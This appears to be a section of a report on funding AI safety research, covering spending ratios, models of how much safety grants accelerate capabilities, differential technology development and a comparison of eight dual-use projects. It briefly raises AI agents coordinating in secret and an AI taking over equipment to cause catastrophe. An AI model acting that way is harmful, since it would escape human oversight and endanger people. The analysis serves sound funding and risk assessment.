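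In 2025 OpenAI alone spent about 35 times as much on research and development as the eleven funders gave to AI safety. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* gives Anthropic's total computing bill for that year as $7.3 billion. If about half went to research, as in the first six months, the two companies together spent around 41 times as much as the funders. Including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would raise the ratio further, while including governments and the companies' own safety teams, which the bulletin leaves out, would lower it. The commenter's 30 is therefore a fair guess, though probably too low for grants alone. Safety grants and OpenAI's computing budget are both about tripling in 2026, so the ratio may not have changed much.

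Systemic safety gets only part of the grant money. According to the bulletin, the OpenAI Foundation's priorities include cybersecurity. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. Another funder, Macroscopic, supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems.

### A simple model of acceleration

A rough model turns spending into time. Suppose all the money spent on capabilities in a year buys 365 days of progress, and that each dollar buys the same amount. Then

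days of acceleration per year = 365 × (program spending / capabilities spending) × f × L

Here f is the fraction of the program's work that spills over into general capability, and L (leverage) is how much progress a dollar of spillover produces compared with a dollar of ordinary capabilities spending.

If capabilities spending is $50 billion, half of a safety program's work spills over and leverage is 1, a program that costs $20 million a year accelerates capabilities by 365 × 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.073 days, or 1 hour and 45 minutes. Programs of this size are realistic. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports one safety organization's funding commitments for 2025, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million whose grants cover research on hacking by AI agents and on sanctions among groups of them.

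The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or L for any of these programs.

| Case | Spending | f | L | Acceleration per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary program | $20 million | 0.5 | 1 | under 2 hours |
| Ordinary program in a crowded field | $20 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | about half an hour |
| Program whose method the whole field adopts | $20 million | 0.5 | 100 | about a week |
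| All safety grants expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion | 0.5 | 1 | about 6.6 days |

The second row uses the estimate from the earlier exchange that 10% more capabilities researchers would bring only 3% more progress. If that is right, an extra dollar buys about 0.3 times as much progress as the average dollar, and the model overstates the harm by assuming that progress is proportional to spending.

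The answer depends even more on which figure for capabilities spending is used as the denominator. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, which would reduce the ordinary program's acceleration to about five minutes. But as the title indicates, most of the hardware this buys is probably not used to develop the strongest models. The true figure for capabilities spending lies between that total and what one leading company spends on research.

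For dual-use spillover, a project that improves one skill should be compared only with other spending on that skill, which may be very small, rather than with the whole $50 billion. Large developers had apparently not yet trained seriously on forecasting when *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* appeared, so a $20 million program might have been most of the world's investment in such training. It would have added little to general progress but could have brought better forecasting years earlier. The same could be true of work on a neglected kind of attack or a technique for getting agents to coordinate in secret. The relatively small scale of safety funding is therefore much less reassuring about dual-use spillover than about general spillover.

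### When leverage is high

Money spent on ideas can also buy more progress than the same money spent on computing. If a $20 million program finds a way to make all AI training 2% more efficient, and companies spend $50 billion a year on training and experiments, the discovery is worth $1 billion a year to them. This corresponds to a leverage of 100 in the model, because half of the program's budget is $10 million, and 100 times that is $1 billion. A 2% gain is not extraordinary for a research method, but very few safety projects would produce one by accident.

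Such leverage is more plausible given how companies spend their computing budgets. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* finds that final training runs take a small fraction of research computing. At the Chinese developer MiniMax, the share was about 12% (90% interval 6% to 24%), excluding one family of models. Most of the rest goes to finding out what works. If several companies would otherwise have had to find a result themselves, publishing it saves each of them some of that computing.

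Training on human feedback is the best-known example of safety research that may have added a lot to what companies were already building. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it turned from a safety topic into standard practice. This growth shows how widely the field adopted the method, but paper counts don't measure how much sooner stronger models arrived because of it.

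The people in the earlier exchange disagreed about this. One participant argued that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, led to ChatGPT considerably sooner. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew many billions of dollars into the field. The researcher who had worked on human feedback blamed the free public release for the excitement. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without attracting attention. On this view, a developer can limit how much finished research speeds up the field by not drawing public attention to the result. But a safety researcher who publishes a method can't control who releases a product with it.

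The same researcher argued that progress had come from making models larger, and that clever ideas from safety researchers had mostly been irrelevant to it. The researcher added that when people who cared about safety had sped up progress, as with OpenAI's training of GPT-3, they had done so deliberately. The researcher had helped develop the method in dispute and so had an interest in this view, but the distinction is useful. Deliberate attempts to advance capabilities are not side effects of safety work, and counting them would make safety research look more dangerous than it is.

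A small chance of high leverage can dominate the average. Suppose that one program in 50 has a leverage of 100 and the other 49 have a leverage of 1. The average is (100 + 49) / 50, or about 3, so the expected acceleration per program is a little over five hours. Two thirds of that comes from the one widely adopted method. If reviewers could tell in advance which method would spread, reviewing all 50 programs equally strictly would waste effort on the other 49.

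Funders often hope for this kind of spread, because a safety method that nobody adopts does little good. But a funder who expects the whole field to use a new benchmark or training method cannot also assume a leverage of 1 when estimating its side effects. Leverage on safety and leverage on capabilities may still differ. A widely used tool for checking patches protects more systems without necessarily making any model more capable, whereas a popular forecasting leaderboard could lead developers to train for prediction in general.

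### Small effects in a growing field

The 2022 posts that insist on minimal externalities are less strict about the extra sales that safer products bring. They argue that hypersensitivity to such effects "proves too much", because even discussing the risk of extinction from AI draws attention to AI and may attract investment, and that is not a good reason to keep quiet about the risk. This argument convincingly shows that some acceleration must be acceptable, but not how much, and the posts do not extend it to work that directly improves general capabilities.

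People on the other side of the debate worry less about any single project than about a habit of tolerating these side effects. Supporters of a program can always argue that it adds only an hour or two of capabilities progress. But 90 programs of the same size add 90 times as much in a year, as the table's last row shows, and the total grows with the field. If safety spending reached a tenth of capabilities spending and half of it spilled over at a leverage of 1, the model would give 18 days a year. The researcher's estimate of less than 1% implies at most about 4 days for the same proportion of people. The two calculations differ mainly because the researcher assumes that people who are not trying to advance capabilities will rarely do so.

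Some participants in the 2026 discussion gave a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for safety research inside AI companies. They argued that money and reputation pull researchers toward work that benefits their employer, usually without their noticing. Mistakes of this kind all favor the employer, so they add up instead of cancelling out. One person considering the fellowship also suspected that the people willing to do short-term projects are those who have thought least about what could go wrong. Another commenter knew several of the researchers and was confident that they cared about safety. That may well be true, but sincere people can have a biased sense of which side effects matter.

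Even so, 18 days a year is not obviously too high a price. The human-feedback researcher proposed judging work by

safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the harm done by each unit of acceleration. By this standard, 10 units of safety with 1 unit of capability can easily be better than 1 unit of safety with none. A field that spends a tenth as much as the capabilities companies should produce a great deal of safety in return for 18 days. If it doesn't, the acceleration is a smaller problem than the wasted money.

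### If companies would build it anyway

The claim that companies will build a capability anyway reduces the harm of funding it, but it reduces the benefit too. Suppose that a program brings a capability forward by t_C months, and that each month of having it earlier does harm h. The program also brings some protection forward by t_S months, and each month of that is worth b. Then

net benefit = b × t_S − h × t_C

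If companies would have supplied both at the same later date, t_S and t_C are the same number t, and the net benefit is t × (b − h). Whether the program does good or harm then depends only on whether b is greater than h. A shorter delay shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so a harmful program stays harmful even if companies would soon have built the same things anyway. The funder still pays the full $20 million, which is a poor use of the money if the program's effect is tiny. The bitter-lesson argument against working on whatever improves with scale is the same objection applied to benchmarks.

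A defender of the 2022 rule argued in the earlier exchange that if resistance to adversarial inputs turned out to be the best way to improve image classifiers, many capabilities researchers would move into the area and safety researchers should work on something else. Companies' interest in a line of work is thus a sign both that it has capability externalities and that charitable money will add little to it. Charitable money may even displace company money, because a profitable company may cut its own security budget if a foundation pays to secure software the company depends on.

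The case for funding is strongest when t_S is much longer than t_C, meaning that companies would soon build the capability but would be slow to use it for protection. Suppose companies would have trained an equally good bug-fixing model two months later, but nobody would have used it on some volunteer projects for another three years. A program that trains the model and uses it on those projects now brings the capability forward by two months and the protection forward by 36. It does more good than harm unless a month of the capability is over 18 times as harmful as a month of the protection is useful. If the program can use an existing model, t_C is close to zero and the comparison favors funding even more.

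### What the market leaves out

Users who cannot pay are one possible source of such a gap, but a smaller one than it first appears, because companies offer free access to general models. According to Jacobs, OpenAI says that over 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and only about 50 million of them subscribe. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic up to $640 million in the first half of 2026, which may be more than the eleven funders gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

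Companies have less reason to do the specialized work of adapting a model to protect a particular group, such as fitting an intrusion detector to the old equipment in a rural hospital. Computing is also scarce. According to Anthropic's filing, customer demand consistently exceeds what the company can supply, so every hour of computing it gives to someone who can't pay costs it sales. Forecasting has a similar gap. Hedge funds will buy forecasts for themselves. But two hostile governments might both be safer if they had the same public forecast of a blockade's consequences, and neither has much reason to pay for the other's copy.

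Timing is a second source. Customers often buy security only after an attack has frightened them. If a threat arrives in month A, the market supplies a defense in month M and a funded program can supply it in month P, which is earlier than M, the program prevents

M − (the later of A and P)

months of exposure, or none if the threat arrives after M. With an attack in month 12, a commercial defense in month 18 and a funded one in month 10, it prevents six months of exposure. If the attack comes in month 20, being early was worth nothing. The funder has to predict the threat as well as the market, and it is easy to overvalue being first. As the human-feedback researcher noted, much early work on problems that need stronger models consists of easy results that someone could get just as well later.

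Early work has more lasting value when later decisions build on it. The 2022 posts cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also cite the internet, which was built as an academic tool without security in mind and is still not fully protected after decades of patches. The 75% figure comes from other kinds of engineering and may not hold for AI. But the internet example suggests funding safety work now, while companies are still deciding how AI agents identify themselves to each other and make binding agreements. If a company waits until customers demand safer rules, everyone may already depend on the unsafe ones.

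Public goods are the clearest exception. Everyone who uses an open-source program benefits when someone repairs it, whether or not they paid. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000. It is worth $1 million in total, but no single company would pay for it. Larger users can sometimes solve this by splitting the cost, and AI companies have contributed something by giving defenders restricted access to hacking models. But the AI companies mostly helped find flaws, which also advertises their models, and left much of the checking and repairing to volunteers.

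Cooperation between AI agents is somewhat similar, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the agent's owner. Companies will build agents that work well together inside their own products, because customers pay for that. They have much less reason to make agents take into account the interests of people outside the deal, or to maintain shared records of how every company's agents have behaved.

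## Which of these projects are worth funding as safety research?

A project that companies neglect may still be a poor use of safety money, because it may also help attackers or strengthen AI in general. Funders who weigh these effects often start from differential technology development, the principle behind the 2022 advice on capability externalities. People who accept the principle still disagree about how much extra capability a safety project may cause and which technologies are protective.

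### Which technology comes first

Bostrom introduced the principle in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, because he doubted that bans could work. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, since many independent countries could develop it. But he thought governments could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in which order. He therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear and to delay biological weapons.

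According to Bostrom, an advance that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security unless responsible countries make it and gain a lead over potential enemies. By this standard, a program that finds software flaws improves security only if responsible people get it first or defenders make better use of it than attackers do.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for research funders, regulators and companies. Coauthor Allan Dafoe also led the 2020 paper on cooperative AI. The 2022 paper focuses on relative timing: a technology that reduces the risk from another should arrive earlier. It recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A later book chapter of the same name, by coauthor Sandberg, gives examples of each class. The last column below adds possible equivalents in AI.

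| Class | How it reduces risk | Example in Sandberg's chapter | Possible equivalent in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons | Training a model to report its confidence honestly |
| Defensive technology | Protects against the risky technology without changing it | Encryption that quantum computers can't break | Patching software before AI systems attack it |
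| Substitute technology | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | An advisory tool in place of an agent that acts alone |

A safety technology does nothing if people don't use it. Sandberg notes that after locks on nuclear weapons became mandatory, the US military took years to install them properly and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Funders should therefore ask whether AI developers would want to adopt a method, as well as whether it works.

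The best precedent is clean energy. Solar panels were uncompetitive for a long time, but their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of its starting level. Early support for an expensive substitute can therefore pay off very well.

The principle is harder to apply to AI than to a single-purpose technology like solar panels, because a language model has thousands of uses. Sandberg warns that it suits general-purpose technologies poorly because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the 2022 paper, claims only that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable".

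### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related philosophy called defensive acceleration (d/acc) in November 2023. According to the d/acc research group, he was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading text of the effective accelerationism movement, which favors faster technological progress. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes defensive acceleration as building technology that makes defense easier without giving more power to central authorities. He includes defenses against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation, and counts prediction markets among the useful information tools.

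Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Bostrom's exception for responsible countries does not meet this condition, and neither does releasing a hacking model only to partners the developer has chosen, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But publishing such a model would give it to attackers too. Funders of a dual-use tool may therefore have to choose between favoring defense and spreading power widely. A patch avoids this choice because it protects anyone who installs it.

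Buterin found a criticism from the AI safety community most compelling. These critics argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world doesn't have time to build all these defenses, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. He conceded that his first essay had offered little on this beyond vague appeals. He now favors legal liability for harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. For instance, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies gave signed permission every week.

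One of his proposals would change which projects need charity by making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI took it over and used it to cause a catastrophe. They would then have a strong reason to pay for security themselves, including repairs to the open-source code they depend on.

Short timelines also affect the choice between projects. A repair protects people within weeks, while a new research field may take a decade to produce anything useful. A funder who expects superintelligence in six years should give much more weight to quick results than one who expects it in fifty.

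### How much extra capability to accept

According to the 2022 safety posts, projects should keep capability externalities to a minimum, even when their purpose is good. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organization Forethought, is more permissive. It proposes limiting the most dangerous AI capabilities, permitting the generally beneficial ones and actively encouraging those that help society manage the risks of AI.

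Forethought worries most about AI that can do AI research or design chips, because such systems could make progress extremely fast. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at these abilities or at other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

A Forethought note proposes encouraging AI capabilities such as forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that benefit both sides, and teaching leaders quickly about new developments. It suggests calling these "artificial wisdom". Governments could support them with grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy systems that meet a set standard. The reasoning is that AI may soon change the world faster than unaided people can follow, so leaders will need better tools before the most dangerous systems arrive. Forethought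 thinks this could justify accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities. The note is a work in progress that outlines the case without testing it, and its author does not plan to continue this line of research.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a project brings some protection forward by 12 months and general capability forward by one. Forethought's approach favors the project if a month of earlier capability does less than 12 times as much harm as a month of earlier protection does good. But nobody knows this ratio. If it is equally likely to be 2 or 50, the average is 26, and the expected value, measured in months of protection, is

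12 − 1 × 26 = −14

The project does good in one of the two cases, but its overall expected value is negative. If the researchers can reduce the side effect to a tenth of a month, the expected value becomes 12 − 0.1 × 26 = 9.4. Keeping side effects small is therefore a good precaution when the harm is uncertain and might be very large. But a funder with a strict limit on side effects would also reject some worthwhile projects. For example, a project that brought protection forward by 60 months would have an expected value of 34 even with a full month of extra capability.

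The two sides also differ on whether the helpful capabilities can be narrow. Forethought hopes for systems that are superhuman in forecasting or policy advice and ordinary elsewhere, like today's chess and Go programs. The comparison is weak, because a chess program needs only the rules of chess, while forecasting wars requires broad knowledge of the world. Prediction, planning and research are on the 2022 list of general capabilities, and forecasting scores have so far risen with general capability. Training a very strong forecaster could well mean training a very strong general model. Both sides could accept a forecasting tool that uses an existing model without changing its weights.

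A charity should also be careful about applying Forethought's conclusion. The proposal combines encouragement for helpful AI with strict limits on dangerous AI. A charity can supply only the encouragement, and without the limits, each month of acceleration is likely to do more harm. Forethought also acknowledges the risk that someone could get around the limits by retraining a permitted model, and a reader asked how anyone would define AI that can meaningfully do AI research.

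The two sides agree about self-improvement. The 2022 list includes AI that improves AI, so its supporters would also refuse to fund work that helps automate AI research. Some forecasting projects may come close to such work, particularly those that train a model to search for evidence, write code and test its own hypotheses.

### Uncertain effects and convenient labels

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) questions whether the principle is defined well enough to guide funding. Technologies that sound defensive can also help an attacker. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first, and an army could vaccinate its own side and then release the disease. When Nielsen discussed brain-computer interfaces, some well-informed people told him they were obviously defensive and others that they were obviously offensive.

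Bostrom's own examples support this objection. He introduced the principle, and in 2002 he used it to recommend building superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, although he thinks it may be essential for protection. Bostrom also listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. The principle therefore can't replace judgment about individual projects.

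Cyberdefense could act like a missile shield, because a country with almost unbreakable networks would have less reason to fear retaliation if it attacked others. This concern applies to work that secures one country's military systems, but much less to repairs to open-source programs that people in every country use.

Even specialists can misjudge a technology. Sandberg describes how Soviet censors thought the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

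Sandberg replies that prediction is sometimes unreliable but not hopeless. It is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. An exploit-writing agent meets the first condition because its purpose is obviously dangerous. A general model often meets none of them, because it has no single purpose, its abilities can jump between generations, and millions of people can use it within days. Nielsen accepts that existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are often reasonably easy to classify. So funders can be more confident about a grant to repair a particular program this year than about a ten-year plan to advance "AI for cyberdefense".

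Sandberg also argues that a technical solution to a social problem is likely to work if it acts directly on the cause, if people can agree on whether it has worked, and if it improves a technical core that already exists. Patching meets all three conditions. An AI adviser for political leaders does not clearly meet the second, because people who disagree about politics will also disagree about whether its advice was good.

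Another problem is that anyone can call their work defensive. Nielsen points out that funders are increasingly giving money to work with this label. Buterin reports that some self-described supporters of defensive acceleration openly describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Other cases are less obvious. War on the Rocks calls it an important open question whether AI that finds software flaws will be more useful for attack or defense, so calling such a tool cyberdefense doesn't show that it will help defenders more than attackers.

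*Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests a stricter standard, which is that a technology should work only when someone is using it for defense. A patch nearly meets this standard, because installing one gives a computer's owner no power over other computers, but a negotiating agent clearly fails it. Few AI tools would meet it completely, so it is more useful for ranking projects than for rejecting them.

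Nielsen himself recommends repeated evaluation by independent people. Having several funders helps good projects, as Sandberg notes, because only one of them has to see a project's value. Unfortunately, the same is true of harmful projects. If n funders judge a harmful project independently and each mistakes it for a good one with probability p, the chance that at least one pays for it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

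If 11 funders each have a 10% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 69%. In practice, funders read each other's decisions, so their errors aren't independent and the true figure may be quite different. Still, a funder who sees that several others have rejected a project should find out why before funding it.

### How researchers and funders screen projects

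Six of the 15 items on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist, the X-Risk Sheet, concern the balance between safety and general capabilities. Researchers first explain how their work improves safety more than it improves capabilities, and then name a way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. They tick a box if any of the following is true:

- The work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
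- It helps with a general goal such as prediction, planning or efficiency.
- General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people.
- The safety gain comes along with, or as a result of, other advances in AI.

A tick counts against the work but doesn't decide the matter.

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed three sheets as examples. One covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves morally. The project's researchers modified a popular software library to make a language model run faster, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the sheet that this contributes to capabilities research. But they left the box for general goals empty, even though efficiency is one of those goals, because other tools already gave similar speedups. Another covers a method for training anomaly detectors, and there they warn that such detectors could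 help totalitarian governments stay in power.

These answers show that the sheet can reveal side effects that a paper might not otherwise mention. They also show the weakness of letting researchers assess their own work, since Hendrycks and Mazeika had coauthored two of the three papers. They left the box for Jiminy Cricket empty because they judged that its side effect makes little difference. An outsider who saw only the boxes would miss that side effect.

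The sheet is also better at detecting general spillover than dual-use spillover. Nearly every forecasting project would have to tick the box for general goals, which include prediction. But none of the boxes covers who else could use the result or whether anyone can control access to it, so researchers on a project to find software flaws would have to raise the danger of misuse themselves in their written answers.

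The Cooperative AI Foundation judges research by its importance, how likely it is to happen anyway and how much progress further work would bring. It gives lower priority to problems that several groups are already racing to solve, and looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. It is particularly likely to fund definitions and tests that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones, as part of its policy of differential progress.

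Sophia Hatz's project at Uppsala University is a good fit for safety funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave her 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) for 2025 and 2026 to develop practical ways of measuring the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risks at different levels of those capabilities. Agents need some of these capabilities to cooperate, so removing them all would be a bad goal. With a good measurement, funders could check whether a training method improves cooperation more than coercion, which they can now mostly only guess. A developer could also use the measurement as a training target, so Hatz may have reason not to publish every detail.

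Other grants on the same list are closer to ordinary capabilities research. A New York University project received $150,974 to help agents adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners in a version of Diplomacy. The project will also test whether exploitative strategies can defeat these agents. That test is sensible, but learning strangers' preferences quickly would also help an agent used for fraud. A £74,344 grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses instead on propensity, supporting research on how models acquire goals concerning others, such as spite, and what kind of training favors cooperative dispositions.

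The foundation also funds work on AI that helps people reason. It gave a Harvard University team $213,707 for a system that helps aid workers negotiate in humanitarian crises. The team will train agents to form coalitions in games and use language models to extract information from case files. It will test the system with members of the public and professional negotiators. People remain in charge of the negotiation, but training the agents could still produce strategies that others might misuse.

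Programs for AI security range from research grants, such as those of the AI Safety Fund, to support for new companies. 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, had launched a program inspired by Buterin's essay. Startups need paying customers, so such programs suit products that can support themselves through sales after some early help. They are much less suitable for repairing free software or protecting people who can't pay.

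### Eight projects compared

Funders can separate the different risks by asking four questions about a project. The first is whether it changes a model's weights, because that makes general spillover possible. The second is who else could use the work, which shows where dual-use spillover could occur. The third is whether any of those users would do harm, because limits on access matter only if some would. The fourth is whether the work would happen anyway, which affects how much good or harm the money can do.

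The answers depend on the details of each project. Those in the table are for a flaw-finding agent and a decision aid that run on existing models, a forecasting benchmark run as a public leaderboard, and self-play that rewards a model for winning negotiations.

| Project | Does it change model weights? | Who else can use the result? | Can anyone limit access? | Would it happen anyway? | Worth safety funding? |
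| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware detector | Only those of a small, specialized model | Attackers who want to check whether it notices them | Yes, by running it as a service | Mostly, since companies sell detectors | Only for users whom companies neglect |
| Autonomous flaw-finding agent | No | Attackers, as easily as owners | Only until someone publishes it | Yes, companies already build them | Disputed, leaning no |
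| Patching of critical open-source code | No | Everyone who runs the code, and attackers who study the patch | Only until the patch is public | Often not, because no single user will pay | Yes |
| Forecasting benchmark scored by Brier | No, but developers may train for it | Any AI developer | Partly, by keeping questions private | Largely, since good ones exist | Disputed, leaning no |
| Calibration training | Yes, unless it only adjusts the confidence a model reports | Any AI developer | Hardly, but there is little need | Partly, since customers dislike confident mistakes | Yes, with a check for side effects |
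| Decision aid built on existing models | No | Governments and campaigns with any aim | Yes, by running it as a service | Partly, since companies sell advice but rarely to both sides | Disputed, leaning yes |
| Negotiation self-play | Yes | Any negotiator, including one facing a weaker party | The weights can stay private, but the method will spread | Probably, once customers want agents that bargain | Disputed, leaning no |
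| Test of cooperative propensity | No | Developers, and swindlers looking for trusting models | Yes, by keeping some scenarios private | Less likely, since outsiders get much of the benefit | Yes |

Patching has the strongest case for funding because it doesn't need a stronger model and directly benefits everyone who uses the software. Sandberg also considers dullness a good sign in a protective technology, presumably because dull work attracts too little money and talent. A grant should pay for people who check reports, write repairs and help users install them, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. The main reason to hesitate is fairness, since profitable companies use the same software and could pay for the patching.

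The case for a flaw-finding agent depends on how many flaws people repair. Suppose that attackers would find a share a of the flaws in some software by themselves, and a larger share a′ once they have a published agent. If maintainers use the agent to repair a share r of the flaws before anyone attacks, the share that attackers can still exploit is (1 − r)a′. Publishing the agent makes users safer only if

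r > 1 − a/a′

If the agent raises the attackers' share from 20% to 50%, maintainers must repair more than 60% of the flaws for users to be better off. The recorded repair rate for Anthropic's scans of open-source software was below 2%. At that rate, users would be worse off even if the attackers' share rose only from 20% to 21%. Companies with their own engineers repair far more, so the answer could differ for their software.

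If the organization running the agent keeps it private, attackers gain nothing from it directly, and every repair helps, except that patches give attackers hints about the flaws they fix. An assessor who trusts that organization might fund a private agent if the budget for repairs is at least as large as the budget for finding flaws. Someone who shares Buterin's distrust of central control might object. Both should be reluctant to fund a public agent, because companies are already building similar ones and a charity would mostly add to the supply.

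A malware detector carries less risk but also adds less, because many companies already sell them. A grant therefore makes sense mainly for a detector that serves users these companies overlook. The funder should also check what data the detector collects, since whoever runs it could use it to monitor people on the network, a risk related to the warning about totalitarian governments.

Assessors are likely to disagree more about the forecasting benchmark. Forethought wants to encourage AI forecasting, and a public leaderboard is a cheap way to do that. Anyone who wants to minimize capability side effects will object that the Brier score rewards general knowledge and so gives developers another reason to train stronger general models. Another leaderboard would also add little to ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests. A private test of conditional forecasts and rare disasters is easier to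 justify on both views, because it could show leaders when not to trust an AI forecaster and would be harder for developers to train for.

Calibration training changes the model, but its side effects are fairly harmless. Better-calibrated probabilities help a malicious user a little, but they also help everyone else who relies on AI advice. The funder should require the researchers to report accuracy and calibration separately, on forecasting questions and on unrelated tasks. A large gain in accuracy on the unrelated tasks would be a reason to reconsider the funding. Companies may not pay for this work themselves, even though their customers benefit, because they may prefer a model that sounds confident.

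A funder considering the decision aid can ask whether it would be happy for a hostile country to have the same tool. Forethought argues that the answer is sometimes yes, since an AI that finds mutually beneficial agreements is useful to both sides even if they are rivals. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tool that estimates whether an invasion would succeed. The funder could offer all parties to a dispute help with finding agreements, and leave out military planning. Officials could still use what they learn for other purposes, and it is hard to measure whether their decisions improve, so it makes sense to start with a small trial in a limited setting, as the Harvard project does with its negotiators.

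Negotiation self-play is the least attractive of the eight projects as safety research. It has improved small models' scores in unrelated subjects, and rewarding wins encourages any tactic that beats the other player. Supporters could argue that society will need AI that can reach agreements, and that safety researchers should learn how such training works before companies use it widely. A better version would reward agreements that leave both parties better off than no deal and penalize harm to outsiders. This would reduce some of the dual-use spillover, but the model might still get better at general reasoning and planning.

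A test of a model's propensity to cooperate avoids most capability side effects because it doesn't train the model. It should include situations in which the other player can't retaliate, and some in which two agents could gain at a third party's expense. Otherwise a model could score well just by protecting its reputation or being loyal to its partners. Developers may train their models to pass any test that becomes popular, so the funder should pay for new private scenarios every year.
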